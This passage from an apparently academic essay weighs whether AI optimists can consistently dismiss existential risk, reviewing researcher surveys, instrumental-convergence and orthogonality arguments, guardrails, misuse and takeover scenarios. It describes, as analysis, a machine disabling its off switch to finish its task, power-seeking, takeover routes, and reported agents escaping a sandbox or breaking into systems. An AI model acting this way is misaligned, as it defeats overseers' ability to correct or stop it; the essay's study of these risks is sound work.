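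Other surveys found lower probabilities. In a 2019 survey that used the same five outcomes, 524 researchers gave an extremely bad outcome a median probability of 2 percent. In 2022, Karger's team found that AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, while superforecasters, people with an outstanding forecasting record, put it at 0.38 percent. Even the superforecasters' estimate is 38 times the threshold of 1 in 10,000.

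Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, has objected to questions that assume the technology will arrive. The question about five outcomes does this, so a researcher who thinks such machines will never exist has to answer as though they will. The three extinction questions don't contain that assumption, yet their medians were no lower. The assumption is also useful for judging the inconsistency charge, because the charge concerns people who already expect very capable AI, and what matters is how dangerous they think it would be once it existed.

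O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking researchers for probabilities at all. They say it treats researchers as having special knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain and varied their views are. They also point out that the organisation behind Grace's survey focuses on existential risk. Grace agrees that the forecasts are unreliable, but she values them because they disprove the common assumption that nobody working in AI is worried about extinction. Most of the criticism does not affect this use of the survey, which requires only that researchers reported their opinions honestly.

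Grace also cautions that some respondents wrote that they had in mind disasters other than extinction, and she suspects that literal extinction may account for only a small share of the 5 percent. Headlines about a 5 percent chance of human extinction are therefore misleading, and the broader term *existential risk* fits the figure better.

### How common the criticised combination is

Counting the researchers who fit Russell's charge would require asking each one whether AI will become very powerful, whether the results will be good, and whether existential risk deserves serious effort now. The published results don't combine answers to all three questions, but they do put some limits on how many researchers the charge could fit.

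In Grace's survey, at most 35 percent of respondents were hopeful and also put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 5 percent. Some of them were answering about machines they never expect to see, or not for a very long time. The charge of inconsistency doesn't apply to them, just as it doesn't apply to Jordan. If about half of the 35 percent expect general intelligence, as in O'Donovan's sample, roughly 18 percent of researchers would be left. Bao's mainly positive group is about the same size, at 20.6 percent, though that figure comes from a different question. Both figures probably overstate how many researchers the charge applies to, because they include people who think the risk is 1 or 2 percent and would like somebody to work on it.

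Grace and colleagues have released their anonymised data, which could provide a better estimate. In the survey, 1,714 respondents said when they expected machines to outperform people at every task. Anyone could count how many of those who expect this within, say, thirty years also gave an extremely bad outcome no chance.

On current evidence, dismissing existential risk is a minority view among researchers who are hopeful about AI, and perhaps a small one. Russell was right that some prominent people in the field dismissed the danger with bad arguments, but the typical AI researcher in 2023 expected good results and also saw perhaps a one in twenty chance of disaster. Holding both beliefs isn't inconsistent in the way he describes, although someone who holds them and does nothing about the risk would need to explain why.

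## Whether AI can bring the benefits without the danger

The charge of inconsistency assumes that any AI powerful enough to bring the promised benefits could also cause a catastrophe. Optimists who dismiss the risk can reply that usefulness and danger may come from different properties of a machine. If so, engineers could build in the useful properties and leave out the dangerous ones, and someone could reasonably expect the benefits without fearing extinction.

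### Narrow tools

AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program, predicts a protein's shape from its sequence. It doesn't make plans, and planning wouldn't improve its predictions. Nielsen notes that AlphaFold and similar systems outdid the best human scientists just by learning from public data. Software that reads medical scans is similarly limited. These tools already help medicine, and they can't escape human control because they don't pursue goals.

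More capable machines might also do their jobs without wanting anything, as most technology does. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow asks why a system couldn't play chess, manage somebody's finances and direct air traffic without having any desires. Gallow calls this a fair concern about the usual argument for AI risk, but assumes for the sake of argument that the machine will have desires.

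Some philosophers want developers to build only tools. The Oxford Internet Institute's *AI is not an agent, AI is a tool* cites Josiah Ober and John Tasioulas, who argue that AI should help people flourish and not act in their place. On this view, an agent must have forethought, intentions and the ability to reflect on itself, all of which today's machines lack. But a machine could escape control without meeting this definition. It would only have to choose steps towards a goal, carry them out and try something else when one fails. Many AI products of 2026 do this. A language model that only answers questions starts to do it once engineers let it act on its answers and see the results.

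Whether the narrow-tools defence works therefore depends on which benefits a person has promised.

| Promised benefit | What the system has to do | Does it take an agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting protein shapes, reading scans | Answer one question at a time | No |
| Fewer car accidents | Drive | Yes, but with one narrow task |
| A cure for every disease | Propose treatments, learn from trials, try again | No, if people do the steps in between |
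| Research assistants cleverer than the scientist | Carry a project through with little supervision | Yes |
| Machines that take over most jobs | Do whole jobs unaided | Yes |

Curing every disease is the hardest case for relying on AI tools instead of agents. Scientists could use a tool to find promising molecules, run the trials themselves and give the tool the results. This would be slower than letting an agent run the whole project, though perhaps not by much, since trials on people take years whoever designs them. Someone who promises these cures could insist on tools and accept the delay without contradiction.

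But few of the people who promise cures want developers to stop at tools, and Nielsen thinks market pressure will keep developers from stopping there. Personal assistants, trading systems and military robots all work better when they can act on their own, and investors pay more for that ability than for safety. Narrow tools could deliver what Etzioni promised in 2016, which is near the top of the table. The research assistants LeCun hopes for and the agents Nvidia's customers are building are further down.

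### Why a machine would want to dominate anyone

An AI agent need not seek to dominate people. The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, argues that people who fear a takeover confuse intelligence with motivation. Intelligence is skill at finding means to a goal, and "being smart is not the same as wanting something". Humans evolved by competing, so our reasoning comes with urges to dominate rivals and amass resources, but engineers don't have to build those urges into AI. LeCun used the same argument when he said AI would have no self-preservation instinct or jealousy unless people built them in.

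Russell can accept all of this about evolution. In his reply, the wish to survive comes from the machine's task:

1. People give a machine an objective, such as fetching a cup of coffee.
2. The machine compares plans by how likely they are to achieve the objective.
3. It predicts that it won't achieve the objective if somebody switches it off.
4. Other things being equal, it therefore prefers plans in which nobody switches it off.

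A machine can have a reason to prevent its own shutdown without fearing death. Suppose a robot is sent to fetch coffee and will succeed unless somebody switches it off on the way, which has a 10 percent chance of happening. Its chance of success is 90 percent if it simply sets out, and 100 percent if it disables its off switch first. If its only goal is to fetch the coffee, it will disable the switch. The same reasoning can favour getting more money, computing power or information, which are the other usual instrumental subgoals.

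This defeats the argument that a machine will be safe as long as nobody gives it a drive to survive. Pinker's distinction between intelligence and motivation is sound, but it gives no reassurance. He infers from it that a clever machine needn't be cruel, but Bostrom, whose orthogonality thesis draws a similar distinction between intelligence and goals, infers that such a machine needn't be kind either.

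Pinker replies separately to the fear that a machine will pursue a badly chosen goal without any wish to dominate. He calls such scenarios "self-refuting" because they require people brilliant enough to build an all-powerful AI and foolish enough to put it in charge untested. They also require an AI that can rewire brains but makes elementary mistakes about what people meant. On the AI's mistakes, Russell answers as he did to Brooks that a machine may understand people's wishes perfectly well without having them among its goals. On people's foolishness, Nielsen points out that the Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand to launch its nuclear weapons automatically if its leaders were killed. Trading algorithms contributed to a crash in 2010 in which markets lost more than a trillion dollars in 36 minutes.

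Pinker also relies on the safety culture of rich societies. Over the twentieth century, engineers and governments learned from accident statistics, and the rate of deaths at work, at home and on the roads fell by more than 95 percent. This impressive record is a reason to expect that companies will fix most of AI's faults. Russell replies that a safety culture consists of people pointing out how things might fail, which Pinker objects to when the subject is AI. Engineers and governments also could not learn from an accident that killed everyone.

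Some of Pinker's case is out of date. In 2019 he wrote that AI worked only on problems that needed no step-by-step or abstract reasoning, and that a machine bent on power would remain "an impotent brain in a vat" unless humans cooperated with it. By 2026 companies were cooperating a good deal by giving AI agents access to the internet, computers and people's accounts so that the agents could do useful work.

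### Whether the pressure is strong enough to matter

Russell's argument establishes that a machine has some reason to stay on and gather resources, but not how strong that reason is. When a machine would gain little by disabling its off switch, a weak preference against doing so is enough to stop it. Suppose the coffee robot's designers also give it a dislike of tampering with its switch, and this counts a fifth as much as the coffee. Disabling the switch would then gain it 0.1 of a coffee and lose it 0.2, so it leaves the switch alone.

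Gallow tests how far the pressure goes in general by imagining a superintelligent agent with randomly chosen desires and asking whether, given several acts to choose from, it is more likely to choose one of them than chance would suggest. Gallow finds that the agent is biased toward acts that leave less to luck, acts that preserve its present desires, and acts that give it more choices later.

A simple case shows the bias towards later choices. One door leads to a single outcome, and another leads to a room where the agent can pick any of three. If its preferences among the four outcomes are random, there is a three in four chance that its favourite is behind the second door. Gallow warns that this isn't a general bias towards survival, resources or power, though it may look like one in particular decisions. For example, if an agent only wants to bring you milk as soon as possible, stopping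 to amass resources would delay it. Gallow concludes that the biases "at best weakly support" the claim that superintelligence would probably lead to existential catastrophe.

This test is limited as a guide to real systems because nobody picks an AI's goals at random. Companies train agents to finish long and difficult tasks, which might strengthen the pressure, because an agent that stops early has failed. But companies also train agents to do as they are told, which might weaken it. Gallow thinks settling such questions takes experiments, not armchair reasoning.

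Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes three claims in the argument for existential risk: that power would help an agent achieve many possible goals, that many intelligent agents would therefore pursue power, and that they would pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. He argues that only the third implies a catastrophe, and that the first two don't establish it. He notes that money would help him with many of his aims, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

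Defenders of the argument usually reply that a misaligned AI wouldn't care about such things. Thorstad answers that misalignment comes in degrees. An AI that slightly overvalued green tea would be misaligned, but it wouldn't conquer the world to get more. A catastrophe would require an AI that gave far too little weight to human disempowerment, or that valued something else enough to outweigh it. Thorstad finds the known examples of misalignment much milder. In one, a program rewarded for leaving few visibly dry tomato plants put a bucket over its head so it couldn't see any. That was a simple system with a crude goal, and he expects systems trained on most of human knowledge to do better. Using Russell's cancer example, he asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would infect every living person with tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

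The refusal is good evidence that language models understand what is wrong with the plan. It is weaker evidence about what a far more capable system would do over months of work, since describing the right action is easier than always taking it. Thorstad himself notes that a machine that wanted to disempower people would gain little by saying so.

Other philosophers think the pressure to seek power is weak in most situations but strong in the most important ones. Tarsney, in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), accepts that an agent often can't rank its options by how much power they bring, and that the theory then doesn't predict what the agent will do. But the theory predicts behaviour better when the agent has a chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. This is awkward for anyone who promises extremely capable AI, because such a system is more likely to have that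 chance.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne discuss a similar objection from Rory Svarc, who compares AIs with countries. States seek power and have conflicting aims, but they don't usually destroy one another. Cappelen and his co-authors are sympathetic, but reply that states hold back partly because their rivals can hurt them, and people might be unable to hurt a vastly more powerful AI. They add that AIs would have more reason to act against people who treated them badly, for example by constantly destroying them and replacing them with better models. If the coffee robot's chance of being switched off were 50 percent instead of 10, disabling the switch would gain it 0.5 of a coffee instead of 0.1, and a scruple worth 0.2 would no longer stop it.

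Gallow and Thorstad therefore have a good reply to people who think that a superintelligence would almost inevitably wipe out humanity, but they don't give an optimist enough reason to dismiss the risk. The optimist in the worked example needed the chance of catastrophe from powerful AI to be below 1 in 8,000. The lack of proof that AI will seek catastrophic power is far from enough to show that the chance is that low.

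### LeCun's guardrails

Besides pointing to AI's lack of drives, LeCun has argued since 2022 for what he calls objective-driven AI. Such a system would predict the results of its possible actions and choose the sequence that best met its objective, and engineers would build in guardrails that no plan could break. The robot's dislike of tampering with its switch is a crude guardrail of this sort, but LeCun's would be absolute, so the machine could not override them to get coffee.

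This is a better answer to Russell than the remark about jealousy, because it accepts that the machine will have goals and make plans. It could also make the machine easier to inspect, since engineers would know what the guardrails were. But a guardrail can exclude only the harms that engineers have thought to describe and the machine correctly predicts. Russell complains that nobody can write down everything people care about as an objective, and the same problem applies to guardrails. They may still be easier to write, since "leave the switch alone" is much shorter than a full account of human values. LeCun's confidence that people will remain the boss of their brilliant assistants therefore depends on an engineering claim that might well be true but doesn't follow from the nature of intelligence.

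### AI as a normal technology

An optimist can also avoid the charge of inconsistency by promising smaller benefits, or at least later ones. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and expect AI to transform the economy over decades.

"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes improvements in AI methods from the development of useful products, and both from the slow process of getting people and organisations to change how they work. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly forty years after Edison's first power station, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. A survey in August 2024 found that 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI, but that it accounted for at most 3.5 percent of working hours.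 The need for safety slows progress further where mistakes are dangerous. A program can learn chess in hours by playing itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers couldn't let them learn by crashing.

The same delays slow the harms. If benefits and risks both arise when people put AI to use, society has time to notice problems and respond. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they deny that capability automatically brings power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. People can limit a system's power by giving it only the access its task requires, monitoring it, making its actions reversible and installing automatic cut-offs. None of these measures depends on the AI having good values. They also think a machine that would turn everything into paper clips would never get the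 power to do so. If it would rob a shop because somebody had asked for paper clips quickly, it would fail at simpler tasks long before anybody trusted it with a factory.

The inconsistency charge doesn't apply to this view, since it implies that the benefits and the harms will both arrive more slowly. But anyone who adopts it has to accept some unexciting forecasts. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor expect 2027 to look "pretty much like the world in 2025". They consider the usual conception of superintelligence incoherent. They also predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

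Huang can't rely on Narayanan and Kapoor's reassurance and also keep his own timetable. Someone who expects AI to cure all disease soon, but expects slow adoption to keep it safe, assumes that hospitals and regulators will move quickly on cures and slowly on everything else. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that mixing their view with the opposite one may produce an "internally inconsistent hodgepodge", which is close to Russell's charge.

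Their arguments about the economy and about safety are mostly separate, so they do allow one mixed position, in which a person expects rapid change but still agrees that people can control AI without aligning it. They say such control "doesn't even seem particularly hard". But rapid change also weakens the safety argument, which relies on each system proving reliable in minor jobs before it gets important ones, because a company in a hurry may skip some of the minor jobs.

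In 2026, AI agents could do a day's programming unaided. The guide had already said that no such advance in capability should count against its theory. That is fair, since the theory is about adoption, but it means the theory has to be tested mainly by how quickly people adopt AI. The evidence on that is mixed. Driverless taxis have spread city by city, as the theory predicts. But AI companies have quickly handed much of their own programming to AI, although they have unusually strong reasons to use their own product and few regulators to slow them down.

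The claim that AI is easy to control has become harder to defend in the past year, because OpenAI's agents escaped from their sandbox. Better use of the methods Narayanan and Kapoor list might have stopped them, so the methods may be sound. But a leading AI company failed to apply them well enough, so even if control is easy for engineers who take enough care, someone still has to make sure that they do.

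Two gaps in the view matter especially for existential risk. Narayanan and Kapoor leave out military AI, saying that it involves secret capabilities and needs deeper analysis. Yet armed forces are among the organisations most likely to give machines dangerous powers in a hurry. The guide also concedes in a footnote that the whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems, which then design even better ones. Its main text says that improving a system's design can't remove obstacles in the outside world, such as the time a drug trial takes. Nobody has shown such a runaway process, but AI agents already do a growing share of the research at leading companies, and many of those companies' employees have asked for ways to slow it down.

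### Two meanings of "intelligence"

The replies so far defend optimists against the charge of inconsistency. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, bring a similar charge against the people who warn of the risk. They reduce the usual argument to two premises:

1. People could realistically build a superintelligent AI, and they would be unable to control it.
2. An AI could have any goal at all, however intelligent it was.

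Together, these premises are supposed to show that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk. Müller and Cannon think both are true, but only because "intelligence" means something different in each. In the first premise it means general intelligence, the whole range of human mental abilities but more of each, while in the second it means instrumental intelligence, which is skill at achieving a goal that somebody else has set. If the meanings differ, the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises.

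If "intelligence" has the same meaning throughout the argument, one premise becomes doubtful. A machine with general intelligence could do what people do, including reflect on its goals. A person raised to care only about paper clips might one day wonder whether they were worth it, and there seems to be no reason a greater mind wouldn't do the same. A machine with merely instrumental intelligence might never become dangerous. A chess program is superhuman at chess but has no information about anything beyond the board, and it would have to consider the wider world to threaten anyone.

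Müller and Cannon illustrate the difference with a foot soldier and a general. The soldier finds good ways to carry out an order, while the general keeps asking what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. They then imagine a vastly improved Go program. People who warn about AI expect the program to work out that it can't win if somebody turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances, but not that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary to allow the program the first two thoughts but not the third.

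Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. A superintelligence could reflect on its goals, but it would have to judge them by its present goal. Suppose a machine whose goal is to make paper clips considers switching to preserving ecosystems. It would compare how many paper clips each choice would produce, and would nearly always keep its present goal.

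Häggström gives examples of exceptions. In one, a stronger AI threatens to destroy the machine and every paper clip it finds, but offers to maintain a mountain of paper clips if the machine switches its goal from paper clips to ecosystems. The machine agrees because the deal leaves more paper clips in existence.

On this account, the Go program is intelligent enough to consider the thought that killing all humans is bad, but it rejects the thought as false because "bad" to the program means "leading to fewer wins at Go". Häggström compares the thought to the claim that the moon is made of green cheese, which a more intelligent mind is *less* likely to accept.

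Häggström admits that the reply fails if objective moral facts exist, any sufficiently intelligent mind can discover them, and discovering them would compel it to act on them. Philosophers dispute all three claims, and humanity might not be safe even if they are all true. If the true morality required as much pleasure as possible, a perfectly moral machine might replace people with something made from their atoms that could feel more pleasure.

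Häggström seems right that reflection needn't lead to kindness. But his reply is less convincing as a description of real AI, because it assumes a machine with a single clear goal that it wants to keep. Thorstad notes that it may not be obvious that AI systems are best described as pursuing goals in that way. Philosophers also disagree about whether a machine with such a goal must protect it. Gallow finds a bias towards keeping one's desires, while Southan, Ward and Semler, in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

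*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* makes a more damaging criticism of the case for alarm. Bostrom's thesis is that a brilliant mind with terrible goals is possible, but people often use it as though it showed that such a mind is likely. Likewise, Pinker's observation that intelligence carries no goals of its own doesn't show that such a mind is unlikely. We can't infer from either claim what goals the AI that companies build will have.

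To dismiss the risk on Müller and Cannon's grounds, an optimist would have to show that a superintelligence would almost always reconsider a bad goal. The human precedent is discouraging, since many intelligent people have reflected on their goals and gone on to commit atrocities. The optimist would also have to give up Pinker's argument that goals have nothing to do with intelligence, because if that is true, intelligence alone can't guarantee that a mind will improve its goals. Müller and Cannon don't recommend dismissing the risk. They allow that they may be wrong, say that instrumental AI could do very great damage if people designed or used it badly, and think existential risk from AI is worth investigating because so much is at stake.

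### Obedient machines and dangerous knowledge

All these replies are mainly about machines that escape control. Nielsen argues that a perfectly obedient AI could also lead to catastrophe, because the knowledge that brings the benefits is itself dangerous. Quantum mechanics led to semiconductors and much of modern medicine, but it also helped to produce nuclear weapons, and nobody could have learned the physics behind the benefits without also learning the physics behind the weapons. He expects that an AI that understands nature deeply enough to transform medicine will also uncover dangerous truths closely related to the helpful ones.

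Nielsen builds on Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, that there may be some cheap and easy technology capable of ending civilisation. Nobody knows of one, but there are worrying candidates, such as mirror bacteria. These are hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the usual molecules, and immune systems might fail to recognise them. Scientists who had been working towards them publicly abandoned the work after considering the danger. An AI that sped up science might find such a technology in years instead of centuries, and make it available to people who wouldn't abandon it. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to bring about the end of the world in the 1990s, and Nielsen cites a historian's estimate that police found enough sarin in its possession to kill over four million people. Its attacks killed dozens. Groups like this have mostly lacked competence, and a capable AI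 could supply it.

Companies can train their models to refuse such requests. Nielsen doubts this will last, because armies and open-source developers will want models without the same limits, and removing them is cheap. The biologist Kevin Esvelt and colleagues found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an openly available model far more helpful with dangerous biology. Nielsen thinks alignment research may even make matters worse, because it makes powerful AI easier to sell without making the dangerous knowledge any less dangerous. He doesn't deny that AI might escape control, but he thinks arguing about it has distracted people from the more basic problem.

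The best reply, which Nielsen also states, is that people can defend themselves against new dangers. They can screen orders for dangerous genetic material, control laboratory equipment and investigate suspicious groups, and they will have AI to help them. Narayanan and Kapoor want most defences against misuse to be outside the model, like these, because a model has no way to distinguish a marketer from a fraudster when either asks for a persuasive email. They think powerful AI often favours defenders in computer security, who can use it to find and fix weak points before attackers find them. Pinker is more dismissive, and counts bioweapons made in teenagers' bedrooms among the "supposed existential threats" that cause needless panic.

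Societies have coped with most technologies by fixing problems as they appeared. Nielsen expects this to work for AI too in the short term, and to make the worriers look foolish for a while. But he fears that a discovery will come too suddenly for institutions to adapt, or that attack will be easier than defence, as it is with nuclear weapons. He admits he can't prove that the world is vulnerable. A friend whose judgement he respects thinks it extremely unlikely, and neither could persuade the other. Nielsen has given a reason to expect great benefits and existential risk from the same discoveries, whatever goals AI systems have, but he hasn't shown that the benefits must bring the risk.

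The narrow-tools defence therefore covers fewer systems. A program that reads scans is harmless, but one that designs proteins can help somebody design a harmful protein even if it has no plans of its own. Someone who promises only modest tools or gradual change can still consistently dismiss the risk, provided they also trust people's defences against misuse. LeCun and Huang promise more, so they would still need to explain why no owner would use a machine to do something terrible, even if LeCun's guardrails worked perfectly and every machine obeyed its owner.

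## Whether the evidence for the risk is too weak to act on

LeCun and Huang could argue that they don't need to explain why powerful machines will stay safe, because nobody has shown that the machines will be dangerous. Scientists normally set aside a claim that has no data behind it without having to disprove it. If existential risk from AI is such a claim, dismissing it is ordinary scientific caution. Praising AI's benefits is different because doctors and engineers are already measuring them.

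The objection that the evidence is too weak is common in the press. Price (2023), a philosopher and former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, quotes a *Washington Post* article that called existential risk from AI "a purely hypothetical risk". *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who calls the idea that AI could destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative". Those two adjectives are hard to reconcile, because if all talk of extinction is speculation, nobody knows that it is unlikely.

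### A measured benefit and a forecast one

In January 2026, Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* on a Swedish randomised trial of AI in breast cancer screening, with about 106,000 women. Radiologists who used AI found 80.5 percent of the cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 percent for pairs of radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12 percent less common with AI, but that difference could be due to chance.

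Few predictions about AI are this well supported. Even so, the trial measured how many cancers radiologists found, and concluding that AI screening saves lives requires a further inference. No trial provides direct evidence about Huang's much broader claim that AI will help "essentially cure all disease."

| | Already observed | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| **Benefit** | More breast cancers found at screening | A cure for every disease |
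| **Harm** | AI agents that broke into another company's systems | Human extinction |

The argument that the evidence for the risk is too weak gets much of its force from comparing AI's observed benefits with its forecast harms. The forecasts of benefit and harm are both extrapolations, and there is data on both observed benefits and observed harms. It is a double standard to use the mammography trial to support predictions of cures, then dismiss the risk of extinction because no trial has tested it.

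Not every sceptic does this. In a June 2020 debate with Russell, published by the Future of Life Institute, Pinker called AI's potential benefits "stupendous", but he meant machines that pick fruit, make beds, lift elderly people and prevent many of the 1.25 million road deaths each year. He was equally scornful of the ideas that superintelligence would cure cancer and that it would kill everyone. In his view, people who talk about either are imagining a solution without saying what it would consist of. Pinker's position is consistent, but Huang can't share it.

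### When unequal treatment is fair

One decent reason to trust a forecast of cures more than a forecast of doom is track record. Medicine has eradicated smallpox and made many fatal infections treatable, so a prediction of more cures continues a long run of successes. Predictions of the end of the world have a dismal record. In his Scientific American article *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet*, Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, cites the "zero percent historical success rate of apocalyptic predictions".

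Shermer's figure is less informative than it looks. Nobody would be left to count a correct prediction of extinction, so the number of correct predictions on record would always be zero. The record does show that people who predict the end on a particular date are unreliable, which is a reason to doubt anyone confident of extinction by 2030. But it is weak evidence about the danger of a technology that didn't exist when the earlier predictions failed.

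Another reason is that the benefits are easier to test. Doctors can try a proposed cure on a few hundred patients and drop it if it fails, but nobody can run a trial of extinction. This justifies more confidence in treatments that have passed their trials, but not in ones nobody has invented. The absence of data on extinction is uninformative, because there would be none whether the risk was large or small. Researchers can still test parts of the case for the risk, such as whether AI systems evade supervision and whether the people in charge notice.

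Benefits can also come in small steps. If AI cures forty diseases and fails with the forty-first, patients still have the forty cures. Investors and doctors can therefore act on an optimistic forecast without being sure of it. People can deal with dangers in small steps too, but only while they survive each mistake and can learn from it.

These reasons support predictions of modest, gradual benefits better than predictions of dramatic ones. If a promised cure depends on AI far more capable than today's, the record of today's AI is weaker evidence for it, and it is harder to justify calling only the forecast of catastrophe speculative.

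### The long chain of "ifs"

Shermer also argues that doomsday would require a long series of events, any one of which might not happen. He takes the series from a 2014 article by the roboticist Alan Winfield, who concluded that the risk, "while not impossible, is improbable". Shermer used the passage again seven years later, in Skeptic's *When It Comes to AI, Think Protopia, Not Dystopia or Utopia*. Winfield gave no probabilities, so the ones below are invented for someone who expects human-level AI but is fairly relaxed about the other events in the series.

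| Winfield's condition | Probability, given everything above it |
|---|---|
| People build AI equal to a human | 0.9 |
| It comes to understand fully how it works | 0.5 |
| It improves itself until it is superintelligent | 0.6 |
| It starts to consume resources, by accident or malice | 0.2 |
| People fail to pull the plug | 0.3 |

The product is 0.0162, or about 1 in 62. Winfield's chain ends only with "a problem". If one such problem in ten becomes an existential catastrophe, the risk is 0.00162, or about 1 in 600. Winfield is right that this is improbable, but it is still sixteen times the earlier threshold of 1 in 10,000. A chain of five or six conditions doesn't produce a negligible number unless several of the conditions are very unlikely. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) illustrates a view like LeCun's with a 50 percent chance at one stage and 1 percent at each of three others, which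 brings the risk below 0.01 percent. Nearly all of that reduction comes from the three 1 percent figures, which are the paper's illustration rather than LeCun's own. The paper notes that apparently nobody has yet asked experts for estimates of its stages.

Such a chain can easily look weaker than it is. Each probability has to assume that the earlier conditions have been met. Suppose someone gives human-level AI a 10 percent chance and superintelligence a 5 percent chance, mainly because they doubt that human-level AI will arrive. Multiplying the two gives 0.5 percent, which counts the same doubt twice. The right answer is their original 5 percent. A chain can also include a condition that isn't necessary for the disaster. Engineers improve AI systems without fully understanding them, so presumably an AI could do the same. Removing the requirement for full understanding doubles the risk in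 the example.

The main objection to the chain is Dung's point about multiplying steps, that disaster may come by another route. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* calls a model conjunctive if disaster needs several conditions together, and disjunctive if any one of several would be enough. The probability of a conjunctive disaster is at most that of its least likely condition, while a disjunctive disaster is at least as likely as its most likely cause. Real disasters usually mix the two. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, warns against concentrating on the scenario in which one research group's AI becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over. Sotala (2016), in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, lists four ways for AIs to gain a decisive advantage over people. In one of them, no AI escapes, because businesses keep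 handing more of the economy to AI for ordinary commercial reasons.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly treats the total risk as the chance of an existential outcome through a sudden catastrophe plus the chance of one without such a catastrophe, for example through a gradual and permanent loss of human control. Anyone who leaves out the slow route in effect assumes its probability is zero.

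Suppose the person in the example, who put Winfield's route at roughly 0.2 percent, also puts misuse at 0.5 percent and a gradual loss of control at 1 percent. If no two of these can happen together, the total risk is 1.7 percent, more than eight times the figure for Winfield's route alone. If they overlap completely, the total is 1 percent, the largest of the three. Sotala's routes do overlap, since an AI that had slowly gained power might then find a way to gain much more quickly.

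Adding up routes can mislead as badly as multiplying conditions. Ten far-fetched stories at 1 percent each appear to make a 10 percent risk, though nobody has learned anything by inventing them. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, reverses Shermer's argument. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, written as So8res (2022), he lists the many things that must go right in technical research, within the leading companies and between governments for humanity to survive. He puts the chance of ruin in our lifetimes above 90 percent. If survival required ten separate successes, each 80 percent likely, the chance of survival would be about 11 percent.

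Soares acknowledges a weakness in this argument, which is that the successes are correlated. A world competent enough to manage one would probably manage others, so the chance of survival is greater than the product of their separate probabilities. A reader commenting below the post points out a bigger gap, that Soares neither states nor defends the premise that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity. Shermer makes doom look unlikely by dividing it into steps, and Soares does the same to survival. Since the number of steps therefore settles very little, a sceptic has to say which step is improbable and why.

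### Checkpoints on the way to extinction

In the 2023 essay *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, published in the magazine Noema, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues grant for the sake of argument that superintelligence will arrive, and ask how it could kill everyone. They write that species have driven others to extinction by competing with them for resources, hunting or over-consuming them, or altering their environment. They argue that AI does none of these things. It can't hunt anyone, people control its effect on the climate, and it depends on humans for electricity and chips. A superintelligence would presumably notice this dependence and want to preserve humanity, much as people have reason to preserve the plants that produce their oxygen.

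Before people became superfluous, machines would have to take over mining, shipping, power stations, chip factories, the building of data centres and all the supply chains between them. Robotics is developing much more slowly than software. Richards and colleagues therefore expect the process to be long, with many "natural checkpoints" where people could see the danger growing and step in.

The physical limits are real, and stories in which a program destroys the world within days tend to ignore them. But a system that depends on people has a reason to keep only as many as it needs, and only while it needs them. People depend on plants and have still cleared many forests. The list of past causes is also weak evidence about a new kind of cause. And the argument covers only rogue superintelligence; Richards and colleagues accept that misuse of much less capable AI could cause "massive death".

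Swoboda and colleagues set the reasoning out as a formal argument, which they call the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument:

1. A superintelligence could threaten humanity only after several checkpoints. People would have to build it, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the whole economy, let it have weapons of mass destruction, and be unable to switch it off.
2. At every checkpoint, people have an opportunity to intervene.
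3. So people are able to prevent an existential catastrophe.

To justify dismissing the risk, the argument would also have to show that people probably will intervene, because people often fail to do what they are able to do.

Swoboda and colleagues think most of these checkpoints come too late. They argue that once a superintelligence existed, it could earn money on the financial markets, win people over, hack into weapons systems instead of waiting for access, and copy itself to many places before anyone tried to switch it off. This part of their reply depends heavily on the definition of superintelligence. Pinker complained in the 2020 debate that one could often replace the word with "magic" without changing the sentence. The complaint is fair here, because a talent for trading and hacking doesn't produce a working chip factory, at least not quickly.

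Their criticism of the earliest checkpoint, the decision whether to build such a system, is stronger because it needs no assumptions about superhuman powers. For that checkpoint to work, people would have to recognise a dangerous system before they finished it, and then nearly everyone able to build one would have to hold back. But AI models have repeatedly shown abilities that their developers didn't predict, and no leading company joined the pause proposed in the 2023 open letter. The AI company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 were asking for a mechanism to slow development, and none exists yet.

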